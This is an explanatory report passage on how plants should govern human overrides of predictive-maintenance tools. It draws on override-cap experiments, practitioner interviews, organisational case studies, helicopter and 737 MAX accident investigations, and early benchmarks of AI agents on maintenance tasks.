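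Inspecting the old bearing only partly shows whether it needed replacing. Even a deeply pitted one might have lasted another six months, and a technician who took the pump apart on the tool's advice may look harder for damage.

Better override rules also depend on staff learning from their decisions. Experienced vending workers gained most from the limit, perhaps because they had seen the results of many restocking decisions. An engineer with as many years on the job may have seen the results of only a few overrides.

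### Why a cap can be dangerous

A limit on overrides works only if staff need few of them or can postpone the rest. A vending worker who has used both overrides allowed on a machine may have to leave too many bottles of one drink in it. That does little damage, and the worker can correct it on a later visit.

Maintenance tools can make many errors at once. Suppose a software update makes the tool underestimate wear in a batch of 12 pumps, and it recommends leaving them all alone. A technician hears grinding in five of them but may override the tool only twice. Because of the limit, three pumps that the technician believes are failing keep running. In a normal month the technician might have needed no overrides, so anyone judging from the plant's records would have thought two were plenty.

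Fear of running out of overrides could also do harm. A technician with one left might not use it on a doubtful pump, in case a worse one turns up later in the shift. Staff might also get around the limit by asking colleagues to enter overrides for them, which would make the plant's records of who decided what false.

Limiting how many recommended repairs engineers may postpone would probably lead to some needless work and the risk that a crew introduces a fault, but limiting how many extra inspections they may order could lead to an explosion. A plant could therefore limit only postponements and allow any number of extra inspections, much as the vending experiment limited only reductions in quantity.

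Even that rule is unsafe for some equipment. If the tool recommends stopping a cooling pump for repair while its spare is out of service, following the recommendation could overheat the process. An engineer must be able to refuse, regardless of how many recommendations have already been refused. For equipment whose failure or shutdown could hurt someone, a plant should not limit the number of overrides, whether they keep it running or shut it down. The plant can ask for a written reason or a second opinion when there is time, and review the decisions afterwards.

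A cap makes more sense for cheap, low-risk jobs where engineers often postpone repairs and the plant has evidence that these postponements lose money.

### A maintenance trial that would settle the matter

A group of plants could adapt the car-parts experiment to test whether their engineers' overrides save money. The trial should cover only pumps whose failure would cost money without endangering people or the environment. Where engineers can inspect a pump cheaply, they should do so first, since that was the best policy in the cost model. The trial would then test the remaining disagreements, where the tool recommends a repair but the engineer wants to keep the pump running.

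1. The engineer records a decision and the reason for it before learning which rule will apply.
2. The plant randomly selects half of these cases and follows the engineer. In the other half it follows the tool and repairs the pump.
3. Staff track every pump for six months, since a pump that survives the first month may fail in the second.
4. A laboratory examines the bearings from the repaired pumps without knowing what the tool or the engineer had said.
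5. The researchers compare the full cost in the two groups, including downtime, faults introduced by repairs and the useful life lost when a crew replaces a bearing early.

The plants should agree in advance on how many failures would end the trial. Engineers should also be able to withdraw a pump whenever its condition becomes dangerous. The researchers would have to count withdrawn pumps in their original group, because otherwise the group that followed the engineers would lose its worst cases and look too good.

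With the costs used earlier, overrides save money if fewer than 6.7% of the pumps left running fail. To have an 80% chance of showing that the share is below 6.7%, the trial would need about 300 such pumps if the true share is 3%, or about 1,600 if it is 5%. The example plant raises about 58 alerts a month. If its engineers wanted to override 40% of them, the trial would leave about 12 pumps running each month, so one plant would need about two years to reach 300. Ten plants could reach 300 in under three months, plus the six months of tracking.

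If overrides helped in some cases and lost money in others, a second trial could compare ways of limiting them. The plants would randomly assign whole crews to unlimited postponements, a monthly limit on postponements, or a system in which engineers correct the tool's inputs and the tool recalculates. Assigning individual engineers would work less well, because a colleague on the same crew could enter an override for someone who had reached the limit. Every crew could still inspect or stop a pump as often as it chose.

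The main outcome should again be total cost per pump, because a drop in the number of overrides does not show whether their quality has improved. To test selective filtering, the researchers could ask all crews to rank their intended postponements by confidence before any limit applies. If the pumps that engineers rank as safest fail at least as often as the others, engineers cannot tell their good overrides from their bad ones, and a cap would only reduce the number of both.

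## Interviews and case studies: what organisations need in place

A trial of overrides works only if someone at the plant reads each alert, has the authority to decide what to do, and can find a technician to look at the pump. Many plants don't meet all three conditions. Organisational readiness means having the data, skills, responsibilities, budgets and routines to use a tool's output well. Most evidence on readiness comes from interviews with people who have installed or used maintenance tools. They can describe obstacles that aren't recorded in work orders, such as a supplier's refusal to explain a fault code, but interviews can't measure how much each obstacle matters.

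### Thirteen practitioners on why projects fail

For a study published in 2017, human-factors researchers interviewed 13 people with experience of monitoring or predicting the condition of equipment. Their fields included trains, railway infrastructure, factories, lorries, gearboxes, highways and nuclear power. One interviewee came from financial services, where lenders have long based decisions on predictions. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews because many of the projects were commercially sensitive. Interviewees occasionally asked them to leave a point out.

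The practitioners thought a project should begin with the decision the tool will support and work back to the data. Projects that simply set out to turn data into information were likely to fail. In the pump example, a planner might need to choose every Thursday which pumps to open at the next shutdown, six weeks away. The forecast must therefore reach at least six weeks ahead, and a ranked list of pumps would help the planner more than an overnight alarm.

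Starting from a decision can also show that a plant doesn't need a prediction. One of the practitioners' examples was a train whose crew knew that a door had failed but not which one. A system that identified the door let them spend the night repairing it instead of looking for it.

Few of the tools could make a complete decision. To plan a repair automatically, software would need data on spare parts, staff and the maintenance schedule as well as the machine. The practitioners saw this kind of automated planning as something to aspire to in the future.

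### Opaque suppliers and traffic lights

Some suppliers sold products whose analysis the buyer could not inspect. Some buyers wanted this simplicity, but it caused problems. Staff at a plant with tools from two suppliers could not always tell whether the tools' warnings meant the same thing. When a company moved sensor technology from one industry to another, such as from utilities to railways, it did not know whether the thresholds still applied. Some practitioners also suspected that secrecy hid basic flaws in a product. Users who did not know where a tool's output came from lost trust in the tool and eventually rejected it.

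The same threshold may not suit two pumps, even if they are the same model. A healthy pump on a flexible steel frame may vibrate more than one bolted to concrete, so a threshold that suits the concrete base could produce constant false alerts on the frame. An engineer can correct the threshold if the tool shows it, but if the tool shows only "high risk", the engineer has to call the supplier or ignore the alert.

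Laboratory experiments gave little evidence that showing feature weights beside each recommendation improves decisions, but a plant can ask the supplier for other information, such as which machines the model was trained on, what triggers an alert, how often the tool was wrong at other sites and when the supplier last changed it. With those answers, engineers can test the tool on their own equipment even if it doesn't explain its recommendations. The plant has the most power to demand them before it signs the contract. Some information may still be unavailable. Vehicle manufacturers, for example, often refused to disclose what their fault codes meant, so developers of other maintenance tools had to find different data.

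The practitioners were wary of screens that reduce a machine's condition to red, amber or green, because the colour conceals uncertainty and can create false trust. For example, two pumps could both show amber because each has an estimated 30 days of bearing life left. If the plausible range is 25 to 35 days for one and 5 to 120 for the other, only the second needs an inspection now.

The practitioners didn't want screens full of raw data either. They preferred displays that highlighted departures from normal and relations between readings. Many users would open the software once a week or less, so it also had to be easy to use after a break. A designer could meet both needs by showing the colour and the range together, with the trend one click away. This advice rests on the practitioners' experience, and nobody in the study compared the displays.

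### Years of running the old and new methods together

The practitioners said that organisations new to prediction had to run the tool alongside their existing maintenance for some time, in some cases several years. During this parallel running, the plant continues its calendar inspections while staff learn what normal readings look like and compare the tool's alerts with what they find.

Measuring a tool's detection rate takes a long time, partly because failures are rare. Suppose a small plant has 50 pumps and 1% of them fail each month, or about six a year. If the tool catches five of the first six failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 36% to almost 100%. If it has caught 25 of 30 after five years, the interval is still 65% to 94%.

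Existing maintenance can also hide the tool's mistakes. If a crew replaces every bearing on schedule, few will fail, so the plant will learn a lot about false alerts but little about missed failures. Technicians could record the condition of every bearing they remove, including those from pumps the tool had not flagged. A badly worn bearing from one of those pumps would be a useful warning before the plant cancels its inspections.

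Parallel running also adds work at first, because staff have to learn the software, interpret unfamiliar data by hand and keep up the old routine. Organisations often buy these tools to save labour, and the practitioners said many treated installation as the end of the project and did not assign enough people to it. Where equipment changes slowly, as in power generation, staff could easily stop opening the software and eventually forget about it.

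Yearly budgets make this worse. The practitioners said that managers renew maintenance budgets every 12 months, while a tool might take five years to prove its worth. Suppose a tool costs 200,000 euros in its first year and 50,000 in each later year. It saves nothing during two years of parallel running, then 150,000 euros a year. The company is 250,000 euros down after two years and 50,000 up after five. A manager who reviews the project after one year sees only a 200,000-euro cost and might cancel an investment that would have paid off. A useless tool would look the same at that point, so the plant needs earlier signs of progress, such as a falling share of false alerts, to avoid funding a bad tool for five years.

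A project this long will probably lose some of the people who started it. The practitioners described several organisations that had lost the knowledge of how to use or support a tool and then rejected it. Suppose an engineer raises one pump's vibration limit because a nearby compressor shakes the floor, then leaves the company. When the plant later removes the compressor, nobody knows to lower the limit, so the tool warns too late. Recording the reason for each limit would prevent this. Projects lasted longer where organisations actively managed training, handovers and relations with their partners.

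### Control, workload and the right person to decide

Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, looked at how a tool changes the work of the person who receives its advice. They used the Smith-Carayon work-system model, in which people are at the centre of the workplace and designers should fit the work around them. After reviewing research from fields that had studied the acceptance of new systems in more detail, they wrote ten propositions about how people make decisions with predictive maintenance. They then asked six experts from universities and industry whether each proposition was relevant.

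Using interviews and case studies, researchers identified four factors that help organisations adopt decision-support tools. The first is trust, both in the model and in the people who built it. A planner who can phone the analyst behind an odd recommendation may be readier to use the next one. The second is control over the decision, which fits experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people used an algorithm more when they could modify its forecasts. The third is that decision-makers have enough mental capacity to think about the advice, and the fourth is that the organisation assigns each decision to a suitable person.

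It isn't obvious who should decide what to do about an alert. The technician has heard the pump, while the planner knows when production can do without it. Practice also differs between companies. Van Oudenhoven's *Behavioral Maintenance Management* describes plans for interviews at a private company where only planners do the maintenance planning and at a public one where technicians can do it too. If both may decide, the plant still has to assign someone to respond to each alert, or each may assume that the other has responded.

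The four factors are plausible, but six experts can only confirm that the propositions seem relevant, not that they are true. Getting staff to adopt a tool is also a different goal from getting them to rely on it appropriately, so a plant that gives staff more control should still check whether their decisions improve.

Workload is the easiest of these factors to overlook, because a tool meant to save work can add to it. Writing about work in general, Demerouti (2026), a co-author of the 2022 study, warns that AI can increase mental load by requiring people to monitor it, correct its errors and learn new systems, while reducing their autonomy. *Exploring the delicate relation between technological innovations and work quality* surveyed 332 Dutch civil servants, some of whom completed only part of the survey. They perceived significantly higher demands after new technology arrived, but also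 slightly more autonomy. New technology therefore does not necessarily reduce autonomy, at least in office work.

In maintenance, false alerts can overwhelm a crew. If a technician needs three hours to reach each flagged pump, inspect it and write up the result, the example plant's 58 or so monthly alerts take about 175 hours. A technician with only 120 hours can inspect 40 pumps, which leaves about 18. If the technician chooses at random, those 18 will include nearly three failing pumps on average. With the costs used earlier, the plant would lose about 74,000 euros a month compared with inspecting them all, far more than the extra 55 or so hours of work would cost. The technician could reduce the loss by choosing pumps more carefully, but that takes good information and time to think.

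### Two companies and ten ways to organise the work

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) draws on two companies that faced such problems. One is a German car manufacturer whose chassis division employs about 1,500 people. Company documents and interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner revealed 77 challenges in introducing predictive maintenance.

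Staff at the car plant wrote rules for when sensor readings should trigger a warning. Operators who received a warning had to inspect the machine, judge whether the problem was real and, if necessary, consult experts and negotiate a repair date. They did this in addition to starting and stopping the plant, preparing production runs and doing basic repairs. Early tests produced many false alarms, so operators collected the warnings and dealt with the most urgent first.

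The other company makes pumps and monitors them for customers. Its software sends an alert when a reading crosses a threshold and also uses machine learning to find unusual patterns that no rule covers. Electricians and mechatronic engineers work with data analysts to decide what each detection means. Weekly meetings help the company improve the software.

At both companies, managers and staff disagreed about how much the organisation had to change. Some hoped to introduce AI as just another tool, while others expected to need much more communication and checking. Herrmann turned these options into seven patterns and added three roles for AI, mainly from the literature. He rates the organisational effort for each pattern on eight dimensions, such as quality management and learning. The table shows these ratings.

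| Pattern | What it could mean for a pump alert | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a controlled workflow | The alert starts a fixed series of checks and repair steps | Medium to high |
| Top-down regulation | Only a few authorised users may change alerts or thresholds | Not rated |
| Bottom-up improvement | Operators try out changes, and a team decides which to keep | High |
| Combination with conventional software | Staff turn the AI's discoveries into readable rules | High |
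| Explanation as teamwork | Analysts and technicians work out together why the alert came | Medium to high |
| Organisational learning | Other departments use the findings to design better pumps | High to very high |
| Communication around the AI | Specialists meet to decide how to respond | Medium to very high |
| AI as a teammate | The software takes part in the meeting and defends its warning | Medium to very high |
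| AI as a powerful tool | One operator uses the software and draws conclusions alone | Low to medium |
| AI as a sparring partner | The operator proposes a solution, then compares it with the AI's | Medium |

The controlled workflow has two versions, depending on how reliable people expect the tool to be. In one, they assume that almost every warning is real. The software proposes a repair, then the workflow books a time, assigns a crew and orders parts while a supervisor approves each step. Herrmann warns that approving these steps could become monotonous and lead supervisors to trust the tool too much. The operators he interviewed also thought that someone supervising a whole series of machines would lack detailed experience of them.

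The other version allows for false alarms. Either the sensors or the operator can flag a possible fault, which the operator can check with the software and at the machine. The operator may then start a repair, only prepare for one, or reject the warning. If the tool was wrong, staff decide separately whether to change it. Preparing is useful when a part takes weeks to arrive, because the plant can order it without opening a machine that may be healthy.

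The bottom-up improvement pattern covers who may change the tool. Managers at the car plant considered giving this right only to a few key users, because they feared that operators would adjust thresholds to avoid work. Staff objected that key users might be overloaded and know too little about individual machines. Under the pattern, operators can try out a change immediately. A team of experienced operators, foremen and people from specialist workshops then decides whether to keep it, checking it against past cases if necessary.

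Suppose an operator raises a pump's vibration limit from 4.0 to 4.5 millimetres per second after several false alerts. The team checks the new limit against two years of readings and finds that it would have prevented 14 of 20 false alerts, but one of the four true alerts would have come 3 days before the failure instead of 12. If a new bearing takes 5 days to arrive, the team should reject the change or keep a bearing in the storeroom. This review takes skilled people away from repairs, and the operator's change may already have delayed an alert before the team meets. A plant could therefore let operators lower a limit freely but require a colleague's agreement before they raise one.

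The idea of combining AI with simpler, conventional software comes from the pump manufacturer's own practice. When machine learning flags an unusual pattern, analysts and technicians first try to understand it. They protect the customer's pump if necessary, then add a rule to the conventional software so that it recognises the pattern next time. For example, they might find that a blocked cooling line caused a hot bearing with normal vibration and low flow. The software could then recommend checking that line and show the readings that triggered the advice.

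Such rules help preserve knowledge when staff leave and make the company less dependent on a model nobody can interpret. Herrmann acknowledges that some people might consider the extra work unproductive. A rule based on one blocked line may also fail on a different pump, so staff have to test and maintain the rules as well as the model.

Herrmann states that neither the patterns nor the effort levels are "empirically derived or substantiated". The levels describe how widely a practice spreads through a company, not hours or costs. He also didn't measure whether any pattern led to fewer breakdowns. The patterns and levels are most useful as a list of choices that a plant would otherwise make by accident. He concludes that no single combination suits every company. One company may wait until AI is reliable enough to need little checking, while another may use an imperfect tool earlier and take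 on the work of supervising it.

### Resistance to change, poor tools or wrong incentives

Research on acceptance starts from the observation that staff often refuse a tool's advice. Some evidence supports the view that they resist change and need training or persuasion. The 13 practitioners reported that operators were reluctant to risk changing a maintenance regime that already worked, even an inefficient one. In laboratory experiments, people also rejected algorithms they had seen outperform a human.

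But the same interviews give at least as much evidence that the tools were poor. Operators at the car plant had to walk to a machine for every false alarm, and the practitioners linked rejection to products whose workings nobody could examine. Two practitioners had started looking for predictive tools on their own initiative, before they had any formal support from management, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of change.

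Incentives can also explain why operators reject alerts. The operator who responds to an alert does the extra inspection, while the savings may appear in another department's budget. If the plant penalises lost production more than breakdowns, operators have good reason to leave a suspect pump running. The car plant's managers feared that operators would manipulate thresholds, but restricting access to the settings would not remove operators' reason to avoid the extra work.

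Staff surveys can't separate these explanations unless someone also tests the tool. PrimaVera, the Dutch research consortium in which van Oudenhoven worked, offers a free method for studying decisions that involve maintenance employees. The consortium warns that the method focuses on subjective experience and cannot objectively assess the quality of the technology or the maintenance procedures. A plant that used it might learn that its technicians distrust the software, but not whether they are right.

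Inspecting rejected alerts would help to answer that. Suppose a tool raises 120 alerts, of which 18 are true, and staff reject 60. If they reject alerts regardless of the evidence, about 9 of the 60 should be true. If an independent technician promptly inspects all 60 and finds only 2 real faults, staff are mostly rejecting the right ones, and the plant should reduce false alerts before blaming anyone. If the technician finds 9, the plant should check when and where staff rejected them. True alerts rejected mainly in the last week of a quarter would point to production targets, while an even spread would fit habit, distrust or a lack of training.

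The truck technicians responded much more strongly to high-severity alerts than to medium-severity ones. They would not have made that distinction if they had simply refused to use new technology.

### The limits of a few willing interviewees

The 2017 study recruited 13 participants from 20 people approached through the researchers' own contacts and recommendations from other participants. People who have left the field after a failed project are hard to reach this way, and acquaintances may share the same opinions. Most of the 13 designed, supplied or introduced the technology, so the interviews include little from technicians who only received alerts. The interviews at the car plant were mainly with members of the project team.

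These samples would be too small to rule out a problem even if they had been chosen randomly. If a serious obstacle affects one project in ten, there is about a 25% chance that none of 13 randomly chosen interviewees has met it, and about a 53% chance with six. These studies also cannot show how common a problem is or which one does the most damage. When someone blames a failed project on weak leadership, for example, there is no similar project with strong leadership to compare it with.

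Six of the 13 interviewees commented on a draft of the 2017 study, all positively. This is good evidence that the researchers represented them fairly, but the interviewees could still have been wrong about why their projects succeeded or failed.

### Six steps towards more authority

Together, the interviews and case studies support most steps in a sequence that a plant could follow before giving a tool more autonomy. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole, and its order rests on practical logic. For example, a plant can't assess a tool's alerts until someone has time to investigate them. The table shows how far each study supports each step.

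| Step | 13 practitioners | Van Oudenhoven and colleagues | Herrmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and failure history | Yes | No | Partly |
| Named decision owner | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity to act on alerts | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Trial beside existing practice | Yes | No | Partly |
| Feedback on outcomes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Review of authority | No | Partly | Partly |

1. The plant chooses a decision and checks whether its data can support it. For the pumps, it needs sensor readings from before past failures, and repair records that distinguish a worn bearing from a precautionary replacement. If the records say only "pump repaired", technicians should start writing better ones before the company buys a model.

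2. The plant names one person who must respond to each type of alert, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The owner needs the right to refuse a recommendation and to call in a technician or production manager. Van Oudenhoven and colleagues support assigning decisions properly, but do not show that a single owner works better than a team.

3. Managers compare the expected number of alerts with the hours, parts and downtime available. If the crew can inspect only 40 pumps a month, the plant can hire help, start with fewer pumps, or raise the threshold and accept more missed failures. It should make that choice openly, because otherwise tired technicians will make it for the plant when they leave alerts unanswered.

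4. The tool runs beside the existing inspections for long enough to meet some real failures. Before the trial, the plant sets limits for false and missed alerts and names the person who can stop it. The budget has to cover both methods for the whole period. The practitioners support parallel running directly, while Herrmann describes shorter trials of changes to a tool already in use.

5. Technicians record what they found after each alert, including alerts they rejected, and someone with the power to change the tool reads those records. Herrmann's car plant intended its documentation to help staff handle later warnings and to improve a machine-learning system. If the supplier alone can change the model, the contract should say how quickly it must respond to an error.

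6. The plant reviews the tool's authority separately for each action, such as ordering a bearing or opening a pump. It should repeat the review when the supplier updates the model, the plant installs different pumps or an experienced engineer leaves, and it must be able to take authority back.

The studies help least with the review. Van Oudenhoven and colleagues argue for keeping people in control of decisions, and Herrmann wants organisations to supervise both the AI and the changes that staff make to its output. Neither gives an error rate or trial length at which a plant could safely remove an approval step. A plant has to set those limits based on its own failure costs and records, and on how easily staff can undo the action.

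## Accident reports and agent tests: missed warnings and unapproved actions

A plant about to remove an approval step should know how such arrangements have failed elsewhere. People can fail to act on a correct warning, or software can act without proper approval. Accident reports describe both failures in more detail than ordinary plant records because investigators recover the data, interview the staff and dismantle the broken part.

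Two well-documented missed warnings occurred on helicopters that carry workers to North Sea oil and gas platforms. These helicopters have a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which records vibration and other signs of wear in the engines, gearboxes and rotors. Engineers download the data on the ground and decide whether the helicopter may fly again. This arrangement is like the one for the cooling-water pump, except that one failure can kill everyone on board.

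### G-WNSR: a reading almost ten times the limit

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter (registration G-WNSR) lost control of its tail rotor about four feet above a platform because a bearing in the tail rotor's control mechanism had failed. It spun through roughly 180 degrees and stopped near the edge of the landing deck. None of the 11 people on board were hurt. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that if this had happened earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have fallen into the sea.

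According to the AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), the monitoring system detected the failing bearing the day before the accident. The system measured high-frequency vibration energy at the tail gearbox and divided it by that helicopter's average, so a healthy gearbox scored about 1, and the limit was 1.75. The score first passed the limit after 6.9 hours of operation on 27 December and reached just over 17 by the end of the day.

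That evening an engineer, whom the AAIB calls Engineer A, downloaded the data. The main software, which highlighted any reading above its limit, showed everything as normal. But the gearbox score was in a separate add-on program that only drew a graph, so he had to spot any problem by eye. The graph covered 82 days, so the two largest readings, both from the last hour, were almost invisible at the right-hand edge. The graph had also rescaled to fit them, which moved the red limit line from its usual place near the top to near the bottom.

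Engineer A noticed the line. He had never seen a reading above the limit, but he suspected one now and asked a colleague, Engineer B, to look. They tried to zoom in. The main software let users zoom in by dragging a box in either of two directions, but in the add-on one of those directions zoomed out instead. The manual described only the direction that worked in both. After several failed attempts, they blamed the strange graph on a software glitch.

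Engineer A still had doubts and made a mental note to tell his supervisor. He then finished the scheduled maintenance and checked the safety-critical work himself, but forgot to tell him. Police had called Engineer A home earlier in the shift about an attempted break-in, and the investigators thought this had probably contributed to the lapse. He released the helicopter at about 11:45 p.m.

On the first flight next morning, nine of the 12 sets of gearbox readings were above the limit, but the cockpit had no display for them. As the helicopter lifted off from its first platform, it swung 45 degrees to the right. The pilots blamed the wind and tried again. They found that the controls responded normally and flew on to the next platform, five minutes away, where they lost control. The company also had specialists in Norway who reviewed each day's data. They found the high readings and phoned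 Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident.

Even someone who read the graph perfectly would have had little time to act. The bearing failed about four flying hours after the first high score. UK guidance allowed up to 25 flying hours between downloads, and the company had set itself a stricter limit of five. If the first high score had come just after a download, the bearing could have failed before the next download was due.

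### G-REDL: a particle mistaken for plating

The second helicopter, a Super Puma registered G-REDL, crashed off Scotland on 1 April 2009 when its main rotor gearbox broke up in flight. All 16 people on board died. The AAIB's *Air Accident Report* (2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in a gear in the epicyclic module, the upper part of the gearbox. A week before the crash, a magnetic detector beside that module had caught a metal particle.

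The monitoring system recorded its first particle warning on 24 March, but no alert appeared on the summary screens of the ground station, the computer that engineers used to read the data. A known fault could cause this. If the system did not close its data card properly after a flight, the ground station received the data but displayed no alerts. The operator learned the full consequences of this fault only during the investigation.

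On 25 March an alert did appear, after the helicopter had left on its next trip. The pilots of the previous flight had noticed nothing unusual, so the operator let the trip continue but took the helicopter off the rest of the day's programme. Engineers found no particles when it returned. A further download then showed 94 detections, and an engineer removed the detector again and found a particle measuring 2.88 by 0.8 millimetres.

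He did not think it unusual. The operator had replaced the helicopter's rotor head on 1 March, and on other helicopters this job had left harmless particles behind, as other operators and the manufacturer later confirmed. But the maintenance manual required engineers who found a particle on this detector to remove the epicyclic module and collect any others from a ring of magnets beneath it. The engineers did not consult that procedure. The ground station's message had directed them to a different work card, for faults in the detection system itself.

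The operator planned to replace the gearbox. Meanwhile, its engineers phoned the manufacturer about an odd vibration trend in another gear, which later turned out to be an error in the ground station. The operator's engineer said he also mentioned the particle from the epicyclic module, but the manufacturer's specialist understood that particles had come from the lower part of the gearbox, and passed this on to a gearbox expert. The two companies dealt with the matter by phone and email rather than on the manufacturer's standard report form. The manufacturer advised that the helicopter could fly the next morning if certain checks found nothing abnormal.

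One of those checks was to identify the particle, using a card that described different kinds but had no pictures. The engineers decided that the particle was silver or cadmium plating, which the card listed as unimportant, and the operator cancelled the gearbox replacement. The operator kept inspecting the detectors whenever the helicopter returned to Aberdeen and found no more particles. The helicopter flew for another 31 or 36 hours (the AAIB gives both figures) before the gearbox failed.

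### Detection, display, communication and decision

In both cases, a helicopter flew after its monitoring system had recorded a sign of the fault. The table shows what went wrong at each stage.

| Stage | G-WNSR | G-REDL |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Correct, but only about four flying hours before the failure | A single particle, with no further sign after 25 March |
| Display | No automatic alert, and a zoom function that misled its users | No alert on the summary screens for the first warning |
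| Communication | Engineer A forgot to tell his supervisor, and the pilots had no access to the readings | The manufacturer's specialist thought the particles came from another part of the gearbox |
| Decision | Two engineers suspected a software fault, and one released the helicopter | Engineers judged the particle harmless, and the operator kept the gearbox |

For G-WNSR, the display was the easiest stage to fix. The AAIB found that the company would have replaced the bearing before the next flight if its engineers had recognised the high reading. Newer software from the manufacturer listed every reading above its limit on the first page. The company had been testing this software since 2015, but its engineers could not switch to it until the manufacturer issued a maintenance manual revision.

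A better screen would have helped much less with G-REDL, because the engineers already had the particle. Detection was also weaker because the ring of magnets, which the designers had added to keep debris out of the lower gearbox, made particles less likely to reach a detector. The system calculated 98 indicators for the gears and bearings of the epicyclic module, but only 18 had alert limits, and none of these covered a bearing.

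After the first accident, G-WNSR's operator required a second licensed engineer to make an additional check before releasing a helicopter. That may not be enough, because two licensed engineers had already looked at G-WNSR's graph, and the AAIB thought each had strengthened the other's belief in a software fault. A physical inspection of the bearing would give the second engineer evidence that does not depend on the graph.

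In both cases, engineers explained away a real warning, once as a glitch and once as leftover debris. This differs from the usual picture of automation bias, in which people trust a screen too much. The debris explanation had often been true on other helicopters, so the engineers had a sensible reason to believe it. But with 16 lives at stake, even a small chance of being wrong justified opening the gearbox.

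G-REDL's operator responded to the particle by watching the gearbox closely. This approach also failed on another Super Puma. According to the AAIB's *Eurocopter AS332-L2, Super Puma, G-JSAR*, the helicopter's monitoring system had detected a possible gearbox problem, staff decided to follow the readings, and an oil-cooler drive shaft broke during the monitoring period. The pilots immediately landed on a platform. Waiting for a second sign is reasonable only if the part will probably give one early enough for someone to act.

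After the G-WNSR accident, the AAIB recommended that European rules require near-real-time analysis of vibration data, with any reading above its limit shown to pilots at least before take-off and after landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) declined. The AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a record of responses updated in January 2026, reports that EASA and the helicopter manufacturers on its rule-making group considered the requirement unjustified and potentially counterproductive. EASA argued that it is very hard to make a system reliable enough to tell pilots to land immediately, because an unnecessary emergency landing can itself be dangerous.

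The AAIB rated this response "Not Adequate", noting that it had asked for warnings on the ground specifically to avoid that problem. The AAIB has the better argument here, because a false warning before take-off delays a flight, which is expensive but rarely dangerous.

False warnings would still be common, judging by the checks that followed the accident. Operators of 253 helicopters checked the same kind of bearing assembly, and by April 2017 they had removed 19, ten of them because the vibration score had passed 1.75. The manufacturer found unusual wear in only one of the 19, so at least nine of the ten removed for their score were not unusually worn. None was in a condition like G-WNSR's.

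Accident reports leave out the times an engineer dismissed a harmless particle and the helicopter flew for years, because investigators open a file only after a disaster. The two cases prove that a warning can get lost at any of the four stages, but not how often that happens, or whether engineers who treated every sign as serious would ground so many sound helicopters that the signs lost their meaning. Hindsight also makes the important clue stand out from all the others that the engineers saw that day.

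### The 737 MAX: automatic action from one sensor

Few maintenance tools act alone, so the clearest example of the opposite failure comes from flight control. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots had minutes at most to respond, whereas a maintenance planner usually has days, but a plant could repeat the aircraft's design choices if it let software stop machines.

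The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In its 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the sensor in use, which mechanics had fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly acted on the false reading, while the captain kept pulling the nose back up.

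Boeing had not described MCAS in the manuals or training that pilots received before the first crash. It expected any crew to recognise the movement as a familiar kind of fault and follow the existing procedure. But the false reading also set off several other warnings, so the crew had to work out what was happening while the control column shook and the instruments showed conflicting values.

The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to turn off the electric motor that moved the tail surface and then turn a wheel by hand. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had done this and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out the shaking column and the switches they had used, so the engineers who worked on the aircraft that night did not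 know how serious the fault was. The same kind of communication failure preceded G-REDL's crash.

By the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the procedure for overruling the software. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor but were flying too fast to move the wheel by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Suppose a plant let software stop any of its 1,000 pumps when a single vibration sensor read dangerously high. If one sensor in 500 gave a false reading that high each month, the software would stop two healthy pumps a month. If two sensors had to agree, and their faults were independent, a false stop would happen about once in 20 years, but one dead sensor could then prevent a necessary stop. The plant would also have to tell its operators that the automatic stop exists, and let them practise switching it off while the process is running.

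### How AI agents perform on maintenance tasks

MCAS followed fixed rules, but an AI agent is harder to predict because a language model chooses its steps, using databases and other software until it marks the task complete. Suppliers could connect such an agent to a plant's work-order system, and several research groups have begun to test how well agents handle maintenance questions.

Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one of these tests, *AssetOpsBench*, at IBM. The original version had a simulated database of sensor readings and more than 140 human-written questions based on real industrial situations. Four specialised agents did jobs such as retrieving sensor data and handling work orders. To answer a question, the main model interprets it, chooses a specialised agent, requests the data, interprets the result and writes an answer. Another language model then grades the run on several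 criteria, including whether the agent completed the task and retrieved the right data.

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios in six areas. It also reports that GPT-4 completed 91 of 139 scenarios, or about 65%, and that GPT-4.1, the best model on the published 2026 leaderboard, also completed about 65%. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

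The types of error are more informative than the score. Agents failed most often when they had to count across many documents, combine data from several sources, or infer relationships between machines that no document stated. In the pump example, an agent might read one pump's vibration correctly but give the wrong answer when asked how many pumps on the same cooling line had needed new bearings that year. It would have to know which pumps share the line, then count their work orders without missing or repeating any.

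This weakness may come partly from how the data are stored. The benchmark deliberately leaves all the reasoning to the agent. The 2026 paper argues that plants should instead record the relationships between machines in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, which the agent can look up. The plant would then have to keep the graph correct, or the agent would look up the wrong pump without signalling any uncertainty.

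*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes an agent system that let users ask which repairs to a chiller they could combine in the next maintenance window. The system also predicted the type of the next work order from the current one alone, using a model built from the previous two years of records. In a case study of two chillers, the order that actually followed was missing from the list of predictions in 14.7% of cases for one chiller and 8.6% for the other.

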